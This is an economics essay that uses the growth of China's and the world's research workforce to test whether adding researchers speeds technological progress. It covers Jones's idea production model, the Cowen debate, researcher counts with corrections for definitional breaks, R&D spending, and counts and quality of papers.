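# Expansion of China's and the global research workforce as a test of adding researchers

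## The question and the growth model behind it

The number of researchers in the world has more than doubled since the early 1990s, and China now has more of them than any other country. The OECD's Frascati Manual defines researchers as people who conceive or create new knowledge, which excludes technicians and support staff. Several leading theories of growth tie the advance of technology to the number of people looking for new ideas. Economists cannot hire millions of scientists for decades to test these theories, but China and other countries have done something close to this for their own reasons. Their expansion is a natural experiment, meaning a change that was not arranged for research purposes but that economists can study as if it had been. The outcome also bears on the newer question of what would happen if AI systems came to do the work of very large numbers of researchers.

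The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that adding people does much for progress. In the interview *Tyler Cowen*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the growth model of Stanford economist Charles Jones, in which population is the main input. Patel said that a tenfold larger population produces explosive growth in that model. He recorded the interview at a conference in 2024, a day after Jones spoke there, and published it in January 2025.

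Cowen replied that Jones has built "far too much a one-factor model" and that it does not predict well. Effective world population, counted by purchasing power, has risen a great deal, he said, yet many areas have not become more innovative, and until about four years earlier most had become less so. He puts the weight on the quality of the best people and institutions. Renaissance Florence had perhaps 60,000 inhabitants and produced art that people still value, which a theory based on numbers would not lead anyone to expect. When Patel asked whether doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate, Cowen said he was not sure. He did grant that a world with a tenth of today's people could not keep up today's economy. But he sees an asymmetry there: shrinking can destroy a company or an economy, while growing it does not bring gains in proportion. (Cowen also has a wider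 case about human bottlenecks to AI, which does not depend on this one.)

Jones answers with a model in which more researchers produce more ideas, and more ideas make everyone richer. The model is short and fits some of Cowen's evidence rather well.

### Why numbers might matter

Ideas differ from nearly everything else in an economy because any number of people can use one at once. Jones (2021), in the lecture *The past and future of economic growth*, borrows a friend's example that only one person can eat an apple, but everyone in the room can use calculus. Similarly, making a million office workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but someone only has to write a spreadsheet program once for all of them to use it. Economists call ideas nonrival for this reason, and Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for working out how they affect growth.

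A company can double its output of phones by building a second, identical factory with the same machines and the same number of workers, without designing the phone again. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. Because everyone can use the better design, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per head. People produce those ideas, so having more people search for them should leave everyone better off, including those who never do any research.

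The review article that grew out of the lecture, Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts this into one equation, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP) instead, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. R is research effort, the amount of research labour in a given year.

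The exponent λ is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes technology advance twice as fast at that moment. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes it advance only 41% faster.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology, A, improves. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth that the same group of researchers can produce, and if β is 3, it cuts their growth to an eighth. If β is 0, past progress doesn't affect their growth.

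The last parameter, γ, combines the others. It equals λ/β multiplied by a term for how strongly ideas raise output. When research effort grows steadily for a long time, income per person becomes proportional to R raised to the power γ. Jones uses a γ of about one third. With that value, doubling the number of researchers raises long-run income per person by about 26%, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26.

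Jones acknowledges that little evidence supports that number. In the lecture he asked how much richer the world would be in 25 years if it doubled its researchers today, and said that economists do not have great evidence on the answer. Rough calculations put γ anywhere from a quarter to 1, perhaps even 2. Doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise incomes by 19% if γ is a quarter, and quadruple them if it is 2. This uncertainty is reason enough to study an episode in which the world did add researchers on a large scale.

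### One doubling, and steady growth

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, roughly the values that fit the American economy, and suppose the research workforce grows by 3% a year. Technology then advances by 1% a year. Now suppose the workforce doubles overnight and then goes back to growing at 3% a year.

Growth jumps to 2% at once but cannot stay there, because technology is now ahead of its old path and each further improvement takes more research than it would have. In the working-paper version of *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) derives a formula for the speed of the decline. With these values, growth falls halfway back, to 1.5%, in 14 years. It eventually returns to 1%, but technology stays 26% above its old path.

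The table compares this with the case in which β is zero and ideas do not get harder to find. In that case, the workforce is constant in size both before the doubling and after it, because otherwise growth would already be accelerating.

| Years after the doubling | Growth per year, β = 3 | Technology above old path, β = 3 | Growth per year, β = 0 | Technology above old path, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
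| 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 2.0% | 11% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% | 2.0% | 28% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% | 2.0% | 65% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25% | 2.0% | 172% |

If β is 3, the doubling has a level effect, meaning that technology becomes permanently more advanced but its rate of advance does not rise permanently. If β is zero, the doubling has a growth effect, meaning that the rate of advance does rise permanently. The two outcomes differ greatly over a century, but over ten years they differ by three percentage points of productivity, which a recession or a revision of the statistics could easily obscure.

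Steady growth in the number of researchers, unlike a single jump, keeps technology growing at a steady rate for as long as it continues. A workforce that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. Each doubling eventually raises the level of technology by 26%, which works out to 1% a year. If the workforce stops growing, technological growth falls from 1% to 0.5% a year in about 33 years and keeps falling, though it never quite reaches zero. Jones compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. To raise technological growth permanently from 1% to 2% a year, research effort would have to keep growing by 6% a year instead of 3%.

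A sudden expansion can also distinguish cases that look the same under steady growth. Suppose λ is 0.5, which means heavier duplication of research, and β is 1.5. The ratio between them is the same as before, so researchers growing at 3% a year still deliver 1% growth in technology, and a doubling of researchers still ends in a 26% gain. Even a century of steady data could not distinguish this case from the previous one. After an overnight doubling, however, the heavier duplication means that growth would rise less, to only 1.4%, and would take longer, about 36 years, to fall halfway back to 1%.

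Cowen's "one-factor" label fits this model in the very long run, but it fits the historical record much less well. The share of people who do research cannot rise above 100%, and years of schooling cannot rise forever, so eventually only population growth can increase the number of researchers. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, however, and Jones attributes only 0.3 points of that to population growth. He attributes 0.7 points to a rising share of workers in research, 0.5 to rising education, 0.3 to a better match of talent to jobs, and 0.2 to more people in work. Growth in research effort, which combines population growth and the rising research share, therefore accounts for about half of the total. But Jones gets the split between those two by assuming that γ is one third, and he calls the exercise a "back of the envelope" calculation,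 so it does not measure what researchers contributed. He has also moved some way from a simple headcount in his work on AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the tasks people must still do are weak links that delay the large gains.

### What "in proportion" can mean

Whether output rose in proportion to the added researchers depends on which output is measured, and on whether the question is about its size or how fast it grows. People who argue about this often conflate three claims.

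One is that papers or patents rise with the number of researchers. If a country triples its researchers and its papers triple, output per researcher has held steady. We would expect this of any ordinary production process, just as more car workers make more cars. But it is weak evidence about growth, because nobody knows how much a paper adds to technology. Constant papers per researcher would mean that β is 1 if every paper added the same absolute amount to technology, and that β is zero if every paper raised technology by the same percentage. If most of the extra papers added nothing, Cowen would be right even though the number of papers rose sharply.

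Another claim is that the growth rate of productivity is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer's 1990 model predicts this, as do the models built soon after by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt and by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman. All of these models in effect set β to zero.

Jones's own theory, usually called semi-endogenous growth, predicts that the growth rate of productivity follows the growth rate of the number of researchers. In the long run, a workforce of ten million that has stopped growing will produce slower progress than a workforce of one million that grows by 3% a year, even though the larger workforce may well have reached a higher level of technology.

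US data rule out the model with β at zero, at least in its plain form. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with the resulting progress, both for the United States as a whole and for particular industries, products and firms. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of US researchers rose by a factor of 23, while productivity growth stayed level or gradually declined. Research productivity, meaning growth divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of at least 23. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, an economy whose technology initially advanced by 1% a year would have reached 23% a year by the end of the period.

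Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. It held for decades, but the last doublings in the data needed more than 18 times as many researchers as those of the early 1970s. Yet this is also the case where ideas got harder to find most slowly, because β measures the growth of research effort relative to the growth of the technology, and chip density grew very fast. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) notes that research effort on chips doubled about once a decade, which is 7% a year, while chip density grew by 35% a year. If there was no duplication of research, β is 7 divided by 35, or 0.2. The same calculation gives about 3 for the American economy and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields.

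*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the available methods, classes the ratio of two growth rates as a "naive" method suited to rough estimates, and describes estimating idea production functions in general as "riddled with difficulties". These problems affect the exact value of β much more than the main finding, because no plausible correction would make flat growth proportional to a 23-fold rise in effort.

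Romer told Cowen in November 2018, on the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, that his own 1990 model predicted "much too fast an acceleration" as the number of researchers grew, and that Jones was right to want some kind of diminishing returns. He still thought putting more people into research could offset part of the difficulty.

Cowen's observation that the world gained people and did not become more innovative is strong evidence against Romer's 1990 model, but much weaker evidence against Jones's, which predicts a constant growth rate when the research workforce grows at a steady rate. Cowen could also accept every number in the paper by Bloom and colleagues. Growth would also have stayed flat during a 23-fold increase in researchers if the additional researchers had contributed almost nothing and a small number of excellent people and institutions had produced almost all the progress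 throughout.

Jones and Cowen disagree about how fast technology would have grown if the American research workforce had stayed at its 1930s size. Under Jones's equation, with β at 3 and no duplication, growth would have fallen from 1% a year to about 0.3% after seventy years. On Cowen's view, it might have been much the same as it was with more researchers. Time series for a single country cannot settle this, because they show only what happened when researchers were added.

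### What a clean test would need

To test the effect of adding researchers, an experimenter would want to know how many were added, have a comparison group that received none, and measure an outcome that responds to the added researchers and little else. The expansion of the research workforce falls short on all three, though to different degrees.

The expansion has no proper comparison group. Jones points out that Luxembourg and Singapore do not grow only through what their own researchers invent; nearly every country benefits in time from ideas created elsewhere. A country that added no researchers after 1990 could still use Chinese discoveries, and Chinese firms could use everyone else's. Anyone can use an idea, which makes the expansion interesting but also spoils the control group. An economist can learn something about papers, patents and local firms by comparing fast-growing research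 systems with slow-growing ones, but much less about how far the common stock of ideas grew.

TFP is an imperfect measure of new ideas because it also rises when capital and workers move to where they are more useful. It has fallen for as long as two decades at a time in Italy and Spain, and nobody attributes those declines to lost knowledge. Counts of papers and patents are cleaner, but they measure research activity rather than its results. The slow arrival of gains makes measurement harder still. Even in the worked example above, only about three fifths of the eventual gain has arrived after 25 years.

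The size of the increase in researchers is the hardest part of the test to judge. Statisticians can count researchers, within limits, but the model's input is the number doing frontier research, which finds what nobody knew, rather than catch-up research, which masters what others already know. Jones thinks China and India were too poor and too far behind in 1970 to add much to the world's stock of ideas. He thinks this is no longer true of China, and he expects both countries to raise global research effort in the coming decades. Headcounts do not show exactly when Chinese research moved from catching up to the frontier, or in which fields. For this reason, Jones says it is unclear how to weight Chinese research, and he leaves it out of his main comparison.

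The prediction of Jones's theory depends heavily on how much weight Chinese researchers are given. Growth in research employment slowed by about a third in the OECD countries after 2003, but with China and Russia included it hardly slowed, from 3.2% a year to 3.0%. The theory therefore predicts that long-run productivity growth at the frontier will stay roughly steady if Chinese researchers count in full, and slow by about a third if they count for nothing.

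## How many researchers were added

UNESCO and the OECD compile their researcher counts from national surveys of companies, universities and government institutes. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), in which two people who each spend half their time on research count as one researcher. Because many professors also teach, FTE counts are lower than headcounts. Japan has 910,000 researchers by headcount but about 706,000 in FTE, according to MEXT's *R&D personnel* (2024), a set of tables from the Japanese education ministry. Doctoral students who do research are also counted, according to Our World in Data's *Number of R&D researchers per million people*, so a country that enlarges its doctoral programmes adds researchers years before the students graduate.

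### The world total and each country's share

UNESCO's worldwide series, which Our World in Data republishes, starts only in 1996. It gives 900.7 researchers per million people in 2005 and 1,419.8 in 2022. The world had about 6.56 billion people in 2005 and 8.02 billion in 2022, so:

- 2005: 900.7 × 6,560 = about 5.9 million researchers
- 2022: 1,419.8 × 8,020 = about 11.4 million researchers

The number nearly doubled in 17 years, growing 3.9% a year. The same multiplication gives about 155,000 researchers in India in 2005 (135 per million people in a population of 1.15 billion) and 363,000 in 2020 (259 per million in a population of 1.40 billion).

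For the other large economies, the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 主要国・地域の科学技術・イノベーション政策動向（2025年）* (2025) compiles yearly OECD counts from 2003 to 2022. The table combines these counts with the UNESCO figures.

| | Researchers in 2005 (millions) | Researchers in 2022 (millions) | Added (millions) | Share of world increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 5.91 | 11.39 | 5.48 | 100% |
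| China | 1.12 | 2.64 | 1.52 | 28% |
| European Union (27 countries) | 1.13 | 2.07 | 0.95 | 17% |
| United States | 1.05 | 1.64 (2021) | 0.59 | 11% |
| India | 0.16 | 0.36 (2020) | 0.21 | 4% |
| Japan | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.03 | under 1% |
| All other countries | 1.78 | 3.97 | 2.19 | 40% |

China added more researchers than any other country, but it supplied less than a third of the increase. India, with about as many people, supplied very few. South Korea is among the other countries in the table. It had 471,000 researchers in 2021, so even if it had hired every one of them after 2005, it would account for less than 9% of the world's increase. It stands out for density instead. By MEXT's figures, South Korea has 91 researchers for every 10,000 people, the United States 45, China 17 and India 2.5. (Korea left the humanities and social sciences out of its count until 2006, so growth rates that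 start earlier come out too high.)

The 40% for all other countries is the least certain number in the table. If UNESCO's average comes mainly from countries that report data, multiplying it by the world's population assigns the same density of researchers to the remaining countries, most of which probably have fewer researchers per person. Jones, using OECD data in 2021, thought the world had fewer than 10 million researchers. If the world totals are a tenth too high in both years, China's share of the increase rises from 28% to 31%.

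The Indian figures also have gaps. MEXT's tables list the same count of 342,000 Indian researchers under 2018 in one chart and under 2020 in another. If India's research workforce kept growing at its earlier pace, it had about 400,000 researchers in 2022, but using that figure would change the world total by less than half a percent.

### China's count since 1991

The OECD's series for China goes back further, to 1991. CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*, a data vendor's copy of that series, lists 471,400 researchers in 1991 and 2,637,193 in 2022, a 5.6-fold increase. In 1998, however, the number fell by 17.5%, and the number working in companies fell by a third. China had 3.6 researchers per thousand workers in 2022 and 4.05 in 2023, which implies a total of about 3 million in 2023.

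The factor of 5.6, however, compares counts based on different definitions of a researcher. In JST's table, China's total falls from 1.592 million in 2008 to 1.152 million in 2009 because China adopted the Frascati definition that year. Until then, only its independent research institutes had used that definition, while companies and universities had reported "scientists and engineers", an older, broader UNESCO category. On the published figures, China overtook the United States in 2005, fell behind in 2009 and overtook it again in 2010.

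Total research personnel (researchers, technicians and support staff) can be used to join the two halves of the series. National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Basic Statistics on Scientific and Technological Activities* lists 1.965 million personnel in 2008 and 2.290 million in 2009. Researchers were therefore 81% of personnel in 2008, under the old definition, and 50% in 2009, under the new one. If the true share in 2008 was also 50%, China had about 0.99 million researchers that year, and the old method counted 1.6 people for every one who meets the Frascati definition.

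Dividing the 1991 figure by 1.6 to correct for the old definition leaves 293,000 researchers and raises China's growth factor from 5.6 to 9. This probably overcorrects, because the government sector, which had most of the independent institutes, employed 44% of China's researchers in 1992 but only 15% in 2008, so the old definition inflated the early figures less. If the correction applies only outside government, China had about 354,000 researchers in 1991 and the growth factor is 7.5.

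China also widened its surveys of companies and government bodies in 2009, which could have raised the new count. The effect looks small, since research personnel grew by 16.5% that year, compared with 16% in 2007 and 13% in 2008.

Another fault has the opposite effect. Before 2000 China surveyed only large and medium-sized companies, so the early count is too low. Those companies had 126,000 researchers in 1991, and nobody knows how many worked in smaller ones. If small companies had another 126,000, China would have had 597,000 researchers in 1991 and, without any change to the definition, a growth factor of only 4.4. That assumption is generous, since a few large companies usually do most of a country's corporate research.

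The most common error is to repeat the count of China's research personnel as a count of researchers. Xinhua's *China leads world in full-time equivalent of R&D personnel* (2023) reported the Chinese science ministry's announcement that year that the country had 6.354 million full-time equivalent research personnel in 2022. That figure was correct, but dividing it by the 1991 count of researchers gives a growth factor of 13.5, more than twice the published one. The error also makes China's research workforce look almost four times the size of America's, when it is about one and a half times as large.

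| How 1991 and 2022 are compared | China in 1991 | China in 2022 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, as published | 471,000 | 2.64 million | 5.6 |
| Researchers, old definition corrected in all sectors | 293,000 | 2.64 million | 9.0 |
| Researchers, old definition corrected outside government | 354,000 | 2.64 million | 7.5 |
| Researchers, small companies added but definition uncorrected | 597,000 | 2.64 million | 4.4 |
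| Researchers, small companies added and definition corrected outside government | 424,000 | 2.64 million | 6.2 |
| Research personnel in both years | 671,000 | 6.35 million | 9.5 |
| Researchers in 1991 against personnel in 2022 (an error) | 471,000 | 6.35 million | 13.5 |

The most defensible estimate is that the number of researchers grew by a factor of 6 to 9 over three decades, or roughly 6 to 7% a year. Growth from 2009 to 2022, which needs no correction for the definition of a researcher, was 6.6% a year, consistent with this estimate.

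About two thirds of the researchers China added after 1991 work in companies, whose share of all researchers rose from 27% to 58%. Part of the increase is relabelling, because the government turned some of its research institutes into enterprises, and the statistics have counted them as businesses since 2000.

Companies are also why researchers make up such a small share of China's research personnel. The share is 42%, against an average of 68% in OECD and EU countries, according to the OECD (2026). Sweden has the highest share, 88%, and China is the only economy in the OECD's database below half. Researchers make up 71% of research personnel in Chinese government institutes and about 89% in universities, but only 31% in companies.

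That 31% may mean that Chinese companies really employ two technicians or support workers for every researcher, or that they define "researcher" more strictly than companies elsewhere do. If China's overall share matched the average of 68%, it would have 4.3 million researchers instead of 2.6 million. This uncertainty is larger than the one the 2009 break creates, and it affects both today's count and the growth since 1991.

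The OECD has also had doubts about China's recent data. In its *Information note on R&D data on China* (2023), it said it would withhold Chinese business research data from 2020 onwards until China answered its questions. Chinese officials later confirmed and corrected errors in the business data they had sent in February 2023, but did not change the totals for research spending. The OECD had also asked about unusual growth in universities and government institutes in 2019, when China's count of researchers rose by 13%.

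American figures also change, because the United States does not report a full count of its researchers and the OECD sometimes heavily revises its estimate. MEXT's *R&D personnel* (2023) put the number of American researchers in 2019 at 1.586 million. JST's table, which uses OECD data from January 2025, puts the 2019 number at 1.435 million, about 10% lower.

### Did the world's research workforce grow faster?

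For the growth model, what matters is how fast the whole world's research workforce grew, since ideas cross borders. Jones calculated growth rates for research employment from OECD data:

| | Before 2003 | 2003–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% a year (from 1981) | 2.1% a year |
| OECD | 4.1% a year (from 1981) | 2.8% a year |
| OECD plus China and Russia | 3.2% a year (from 1991) | 3.0% a year |

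At the rates in the last row, the combined research workforce of the OECD, China and Russia grew 2.3-fold between 1991 and 2018. UNESCO's figures, which cover more countries and later years, show faster growth. Extending them back to 1991 at Jones's rates gives about 3.8 million researchers worldwide that year, so the number had roughly tripled by 2022.

China's entry offset most of the slowdown in research workforce growth in the rich countries, so the world's research workforce grew at a roughly steady rate, not a faster one. Russia's research workforce shrank in the 1990s, which lowered the early growth rate for the wider group and slightly complicates the comparison.

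The expansion looks like a large shock from inside China, but worldwide it roughly continued the existing trend. Jones's model therefore predicts no burst of faster progress after 2003, so the absence of one would hardly count against it.

Jones's growth rate after 2003 is apparently too low, because it includes the artificial drop in China's researcher count in 2009. He describes how he filled in missing Russian years but mentions no adjustment for China. In JST's table, the combined research workforce of China, the United States, the European Union and Japan grew by 3.1% a year from 2003 to 2018 on the published figures, very close to Jones's rate. With China's 2003 figure converted to the new definition, it grew by 3.7%. China has less weight in Jones's larger group, where the same correction would raise growth after 2003 from 3.0% to around 3.5%. The rate before 2003 hardly changes, because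 both years used to calculate it are under the old definition. World growth in researchers therefore probably did rise after 2003, but only slightly, from 3.2% to around 3.5% a year.

The research workforce has risen more since Jones's data end. From 2018 to 2021 the combined workforce of the same four economies grew by 5.4% a year, with China supplying 55% of the increase and the United States 23%. That is a short period, and it includes the 2019 jump in China that the OECD questioned. Still, rich countries have clearly kept hiring. According to the OECD, researchers rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of all workers in the average OECD country between 2015 and 2024. China's share was far lower, at 0.4% in 2023. If the world's research workforce did start growing faster, it did so around 2019, and under the model there is little reason to expect much of the effect to show in productivity statistics yet.

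Even a completely successful expansion on this scale would be hard to see in national accounts. Without the researchers China added between 2005 and 2022, the world would have had 9.9 million researchers in 2022 instead of 11.4 million. The additions thus made the world's research workforce 15% larger, or 21% larger after correcting for the 2009 break. If each added researcher contributes as much as the average one, and γ is one third, the value Jones prefers, this eventually raises income per person by 5 or 6%. Most of that gain would take decades to arrive, adding a little over a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. If γ is 1, the eventual gain is 15 to 21%.

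### Doctorates and spending

Doctorates are a narrower measure of trained people. Chinese universities awarded 53,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, and American universities awarded 45,000 in 2023, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). China's 18% lead in doctorates is much smaller than its lead in researchers. China produces about 20 new science and engineering doctorates a year for every thousand researchers, and the United States produces about 27. This suggests that Chinese researchers are less likely than American ones to hold a doctorate, though one year's graduates are only a rough guide to the whole workforce.

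Some of the American total also comes from other countries' expansion of education, because it includes people who grew up and earned a first degree in countries such as China or India, then stayed in the United States after a doctorate. Students on temporary visas earned 38% of American science and engineering doctorates in 2024, and about three quarters of such graduates are still in the country five years later.

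The OECD (2026) estimates that China's research spending passed that of the United States only in 2024. The National Science Board puts that year's spending at $1.028 trillion for China and $1.009 trillion for the United States. Both comparisons use purchasing power parity, which converts currencies by what they buy at home. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States in 2024, up from 44% in 2014 and 8% in 2004.

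Neither exchange rates nor purchasing power parities are right for converting research spending. Exchange rates understate what a Chinese laboratory gets for its money, because salaries and buildings cost less in China than in America. Purchasing power parities correct for this, but they are designed for the whole economy, and laboratories buy a different mix of goods. An imported microscope, for example, costs about the same in Shanghai as in Boston. The comparison also depends on which parity is used. At the OECD's latest parity of 3.5 yuan to the dollar, China spent 102% of the American total in 2024. At 4 yuan, the parity for 2020, it spent 90 to 95%. *China Opens Lab Doors to Shared Global R&D* (Qi, 2026) converts China's 2025 spending of 3.92 trillion yuan to $569 billion, but at 3.5 yuan to the dollar it comes to about $1.1 trillion.

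China's research spending has also grown much faster than its number of researchers. Between 2003 and 2022 spending rose 14-fold in JST's figures, which are adjusted for purchasing power parity but not for inflation. The number of researchers rose about threefold in the published figures, or fivefold after correcting for the 2009 break. Inflation accounts for part of the gap. The rest reflects higher salaries, more equipment, and more technicians and support staff, whose pay counts as research spending although they do not count as researchers.

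Research spending can rise without an increase in research effort, as it might if a company doubled the pay of the same hundred engineers. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for this in their American data by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. A plain count, by contrast, ignores differences in spending per researcher, so it gives the same weight to a researcher with an expensive laboratory and one with a laptop.

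The gap between share of researchers and share of research spending is largest for the United States, which has about 14% of the world's researchers and, by the National Science Board's estimate, 29% of the spending. China has about 23% of the researchers and 30% of the spending. In 2021 the United States spent about $500,000 per researcher, and in 2022 China spent about $310,000 at purchasing power parity, more than the European Union's $260,000. If Chinese companies classed more of their technical staff as researchers, bringing the country's total to 4.3 million instead of 2.6 million, China's figure would be about $190,000.

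## Scientific papers: how many, how good, and who uses them

The number of scientific papers has grown at least as fast as the number of researchers, so the expansion passes the easiest test of whether output keeps pace with the workforce. The National Science Board counts 3.5 million science and engineering articles worldwide in 2024. Authors in China wrote 31% of them, authors in the United States 12% and authors in India 7%. China and India supplied most of the growth in yearly output after 2014, while output grew only a little in Germany and Britain and shrank in Japan.

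### Papers per researcher

No single series gives consistent article counts back to 1990. The World Bank republishes the Board's counts from 1996 onwards, but Our World in Data (2026) warns that the figures before 2003 come from older editions and may not match the later ones. Knoema's *Artigos técnicos e científicos*, a data vendor's copy of what appears to be the same series, shows Chinese articles tripling from 53,285 in 2000 to 165,867 in 2005, but part of that increase may come from the change of source.

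A usable comparison starts in 2003. Plume and van Weijen (2014), writing on the blog of the publishing platform SciELO, counted 1.3 million articles that year. The total for 2022 was 3.34 million, according to Knoema's *Number of scientific and technical journal articles*. The world had about 5.5 million researchers in 2003, if their number was already growing at its later rate, and 11.4 million in 2022, so:

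- 2003: 1.30 million ÷ 5.5 million = 0.24 articles per researcher
- 2022: 3.34 million ÷ 11.4 million = 0.29 articles per researcher

Articles per researcher thus rose by a little under a quarter, although the two article counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of document. *A Century of Science* (2017) found that papers and authors grew at nearly the same pace over a longer period. Between 1900 and 2015, the number of publishing authors doubled every 11 years and the number of papers every 12.

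China's articles per researcher also rose, from 0.25 in 2010 to 0.34 in 2022. The number of articles grew 2.9-fold, from 309,193 to 898,949, while the number of researchers grew about 2.1-fold. This is the cleanest period to compare because it begins after China changed its definition of a researcher.

Comparing countries with one another is less informative:

| | Articles in 2024 | Researchers, latest count | Articles per researcher |
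|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.09 million | 3.0 million (2023) | 0.36 |
| United States | 0.42 million | 1.64 million (2021) | 0.26 |
| India | 0.25 million | 0.36 million (2020) | 0.67 |
| World | 3.5 million | 11.4 million (2022) | 0.31 |

Articles per researcher depends partly on where researchers work, so India's ratio, two and a half times the American one, doesn't show that an Indian researcher gets that much more done. University researchers write the large majority of papers, but universities perform only 11% of American research, while businesses perform 77%. In China, about 1.1 million of the 2.64 million researchers in 2022 worked outside companies. If they wrote nearly all of that year's articles, they produced roughly 0.8 each. When a country adds researchers mainly in companies, as China did, articles per researcher should fall even if every scientist works as before. China's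 ratio rose, so output per university scientist must have risen by more than the national figure.

Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026), in *Growth of global science*, ran a similar test on universities alone. Between 2000 and 2021, the number of papers in Web of Science, one of the two main databases, tripled while the number of university researchers doubled. Papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3 a year, with little or no gain after 2015. These figures are slightly too high, because the papers come from the whole world and the researchers from only 47 countries. But those countries produce more than 90% of the papers, so the mismatch can explain only a small part of the 65% rise. Higher spending per researcher is a likelier explanation, because papers per unit of university research spending have been roughly flat since 2003.

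China's share of the growth in papers also looks roughly proportional to its share of the added researchers. In the same data, papers with only mainland Chinese addresses rose from under 3% of the world total to 18%. Those shares imply that China contributed about a quarter of the world's growth in papers, though Tijssen and colleagues put its contribution at 36%. China supplied 28% of the researchers the world added between 2005 and 2022.

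### What inflates the counts

Co-authorship distorts the ratios that add up individual researchers' publication lists. If ten scientists who used to write one paper each start putting their names on one another's work, their lists add up to 100 papers, though only ten exist. Dividing all papers by all researchers, as above, avoids this problem because it counts each paper once.

Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, corrected for co-authorship in the records of more than 40,000 researchers between 1900 and 2013. When they split the credit for each paper among its authors, output per researcher did not rise and mostly fell, according to Retraction Watch's *Researchers’ productivity hasn’t increased in a century, study suggests* (2016). They found no change when they counted only first-author papers.

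The same holds in computer science, where papers have grown exceptionally fast. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, compared preprints (papers that authors post online before or without formal publication) from 2010–2012 with those from 2023–2025:

| Computer science preprints | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year on which an author appears | 1.54 | 2.36 | +53% |
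| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 | +80% |
| Papers per author with credit shared | 0.58 | 0.50 | −15% |

Essentially all the growth came from more authors, including from 2022 to 2025, when many scientists began writing with AI. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019) found in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* that authors outnumbered papers by a growing margin between 1990 and 2012.

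The average stayed stable even though established authors published more. Li and colleagues found that people who published in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output by 41%, when credit for each paper is divided among its authors. Newcomers made up about two thirds of authors by 2025, and each produced a third as much as the established authors, at least at first, which brought the average back down. Some of these newcomers were already researchers, since about three quarters of the people who join this archive have published elsewhere before and may still do so.

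Database coverage is harder to correct for. When a database adds a journal, the journal's papers enter the count even if scientists had been writing them for years. *Please, no more scientific journals!* (2019) reports that one widely used list grew from 6,443 journals to 8,860 in a decade, while the papers it counted rose from 905,349 to 1,398,003. Papers per journal rose by only 12%, so most of the 54% increase came with the extra journals. Presumably some of these were newly founded, and others already existed but had not been on the list.

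The databases also differ in what they cover. The *Technical Appendix* (2026) from NCSES, the American statistical agency that prepares the Board's figures, cites a comparison in which Scopus held 27 million documents and Web of Science 23 million, with only 18 million in both. The Board uses Scopus, which requires an English title and abstract. A Chinese chemist who switches from a purely Chinese-language journal to an English one therefore adds to the count without doing more research.

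For years, Chinese universities paid bonuses for papers in internationally indexed journals, until the government told them to stop in 2020. Such bonuses give researchers a reason to change journals, split one result into several papers, or write up work they would otherwise have left unpublished. Tijssen and colleagues suggest that waning pressure to publish, in China among other places, could be why papers per researcher stopped rising. But the levelling-off began about five years before the ban, so the ban cannot have started it.

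Wider database coverage and publication bonuses both make the number of papers grow faster than the amount of research. The number of articles published worldwide grew by about 5.1% a year between 2003 and 2022, while the number of researchers grew by 3.9%. If coverage and bonuses account for a little over one percentage point of the annual growth in articles, articles per researcher did not rise. The data support only the conclusion that papers grew roughly in proportion to researchers.

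### How good the papers are

China's share of articles in the best journals has risen too much for the added researchers to have written mostly worthless papers. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, selected 461 English-language journals that rank in the top tenth of their fields by two citation measures. Between 2000 and 2021 China's share of the articles in them rose from 1.1% to 25.8%, and in materials science it reached 45.2%. By 2021 China published the most articles in these journals in 7 of 20 fields, and the United States led in the other 13.

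A journal's rank is a poor guide to any one article, so analysts also count citations. Field-weighted citation impact divides the citations a paper receives by the world average for papers of the same field, year and type, which makes a score of 1 average. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, reports that Chinese papers without foreign co-authors went from 0.85 in 2018 to about 1.01 in 2025, while their number grew from 464,000 to 1.08 million. (For China's total output, which rose from 604,000 papers to 1.31 million, Wagner gives growth of 54%. The increase is 117%, and 54% is what it makes up of the 2025 total.)

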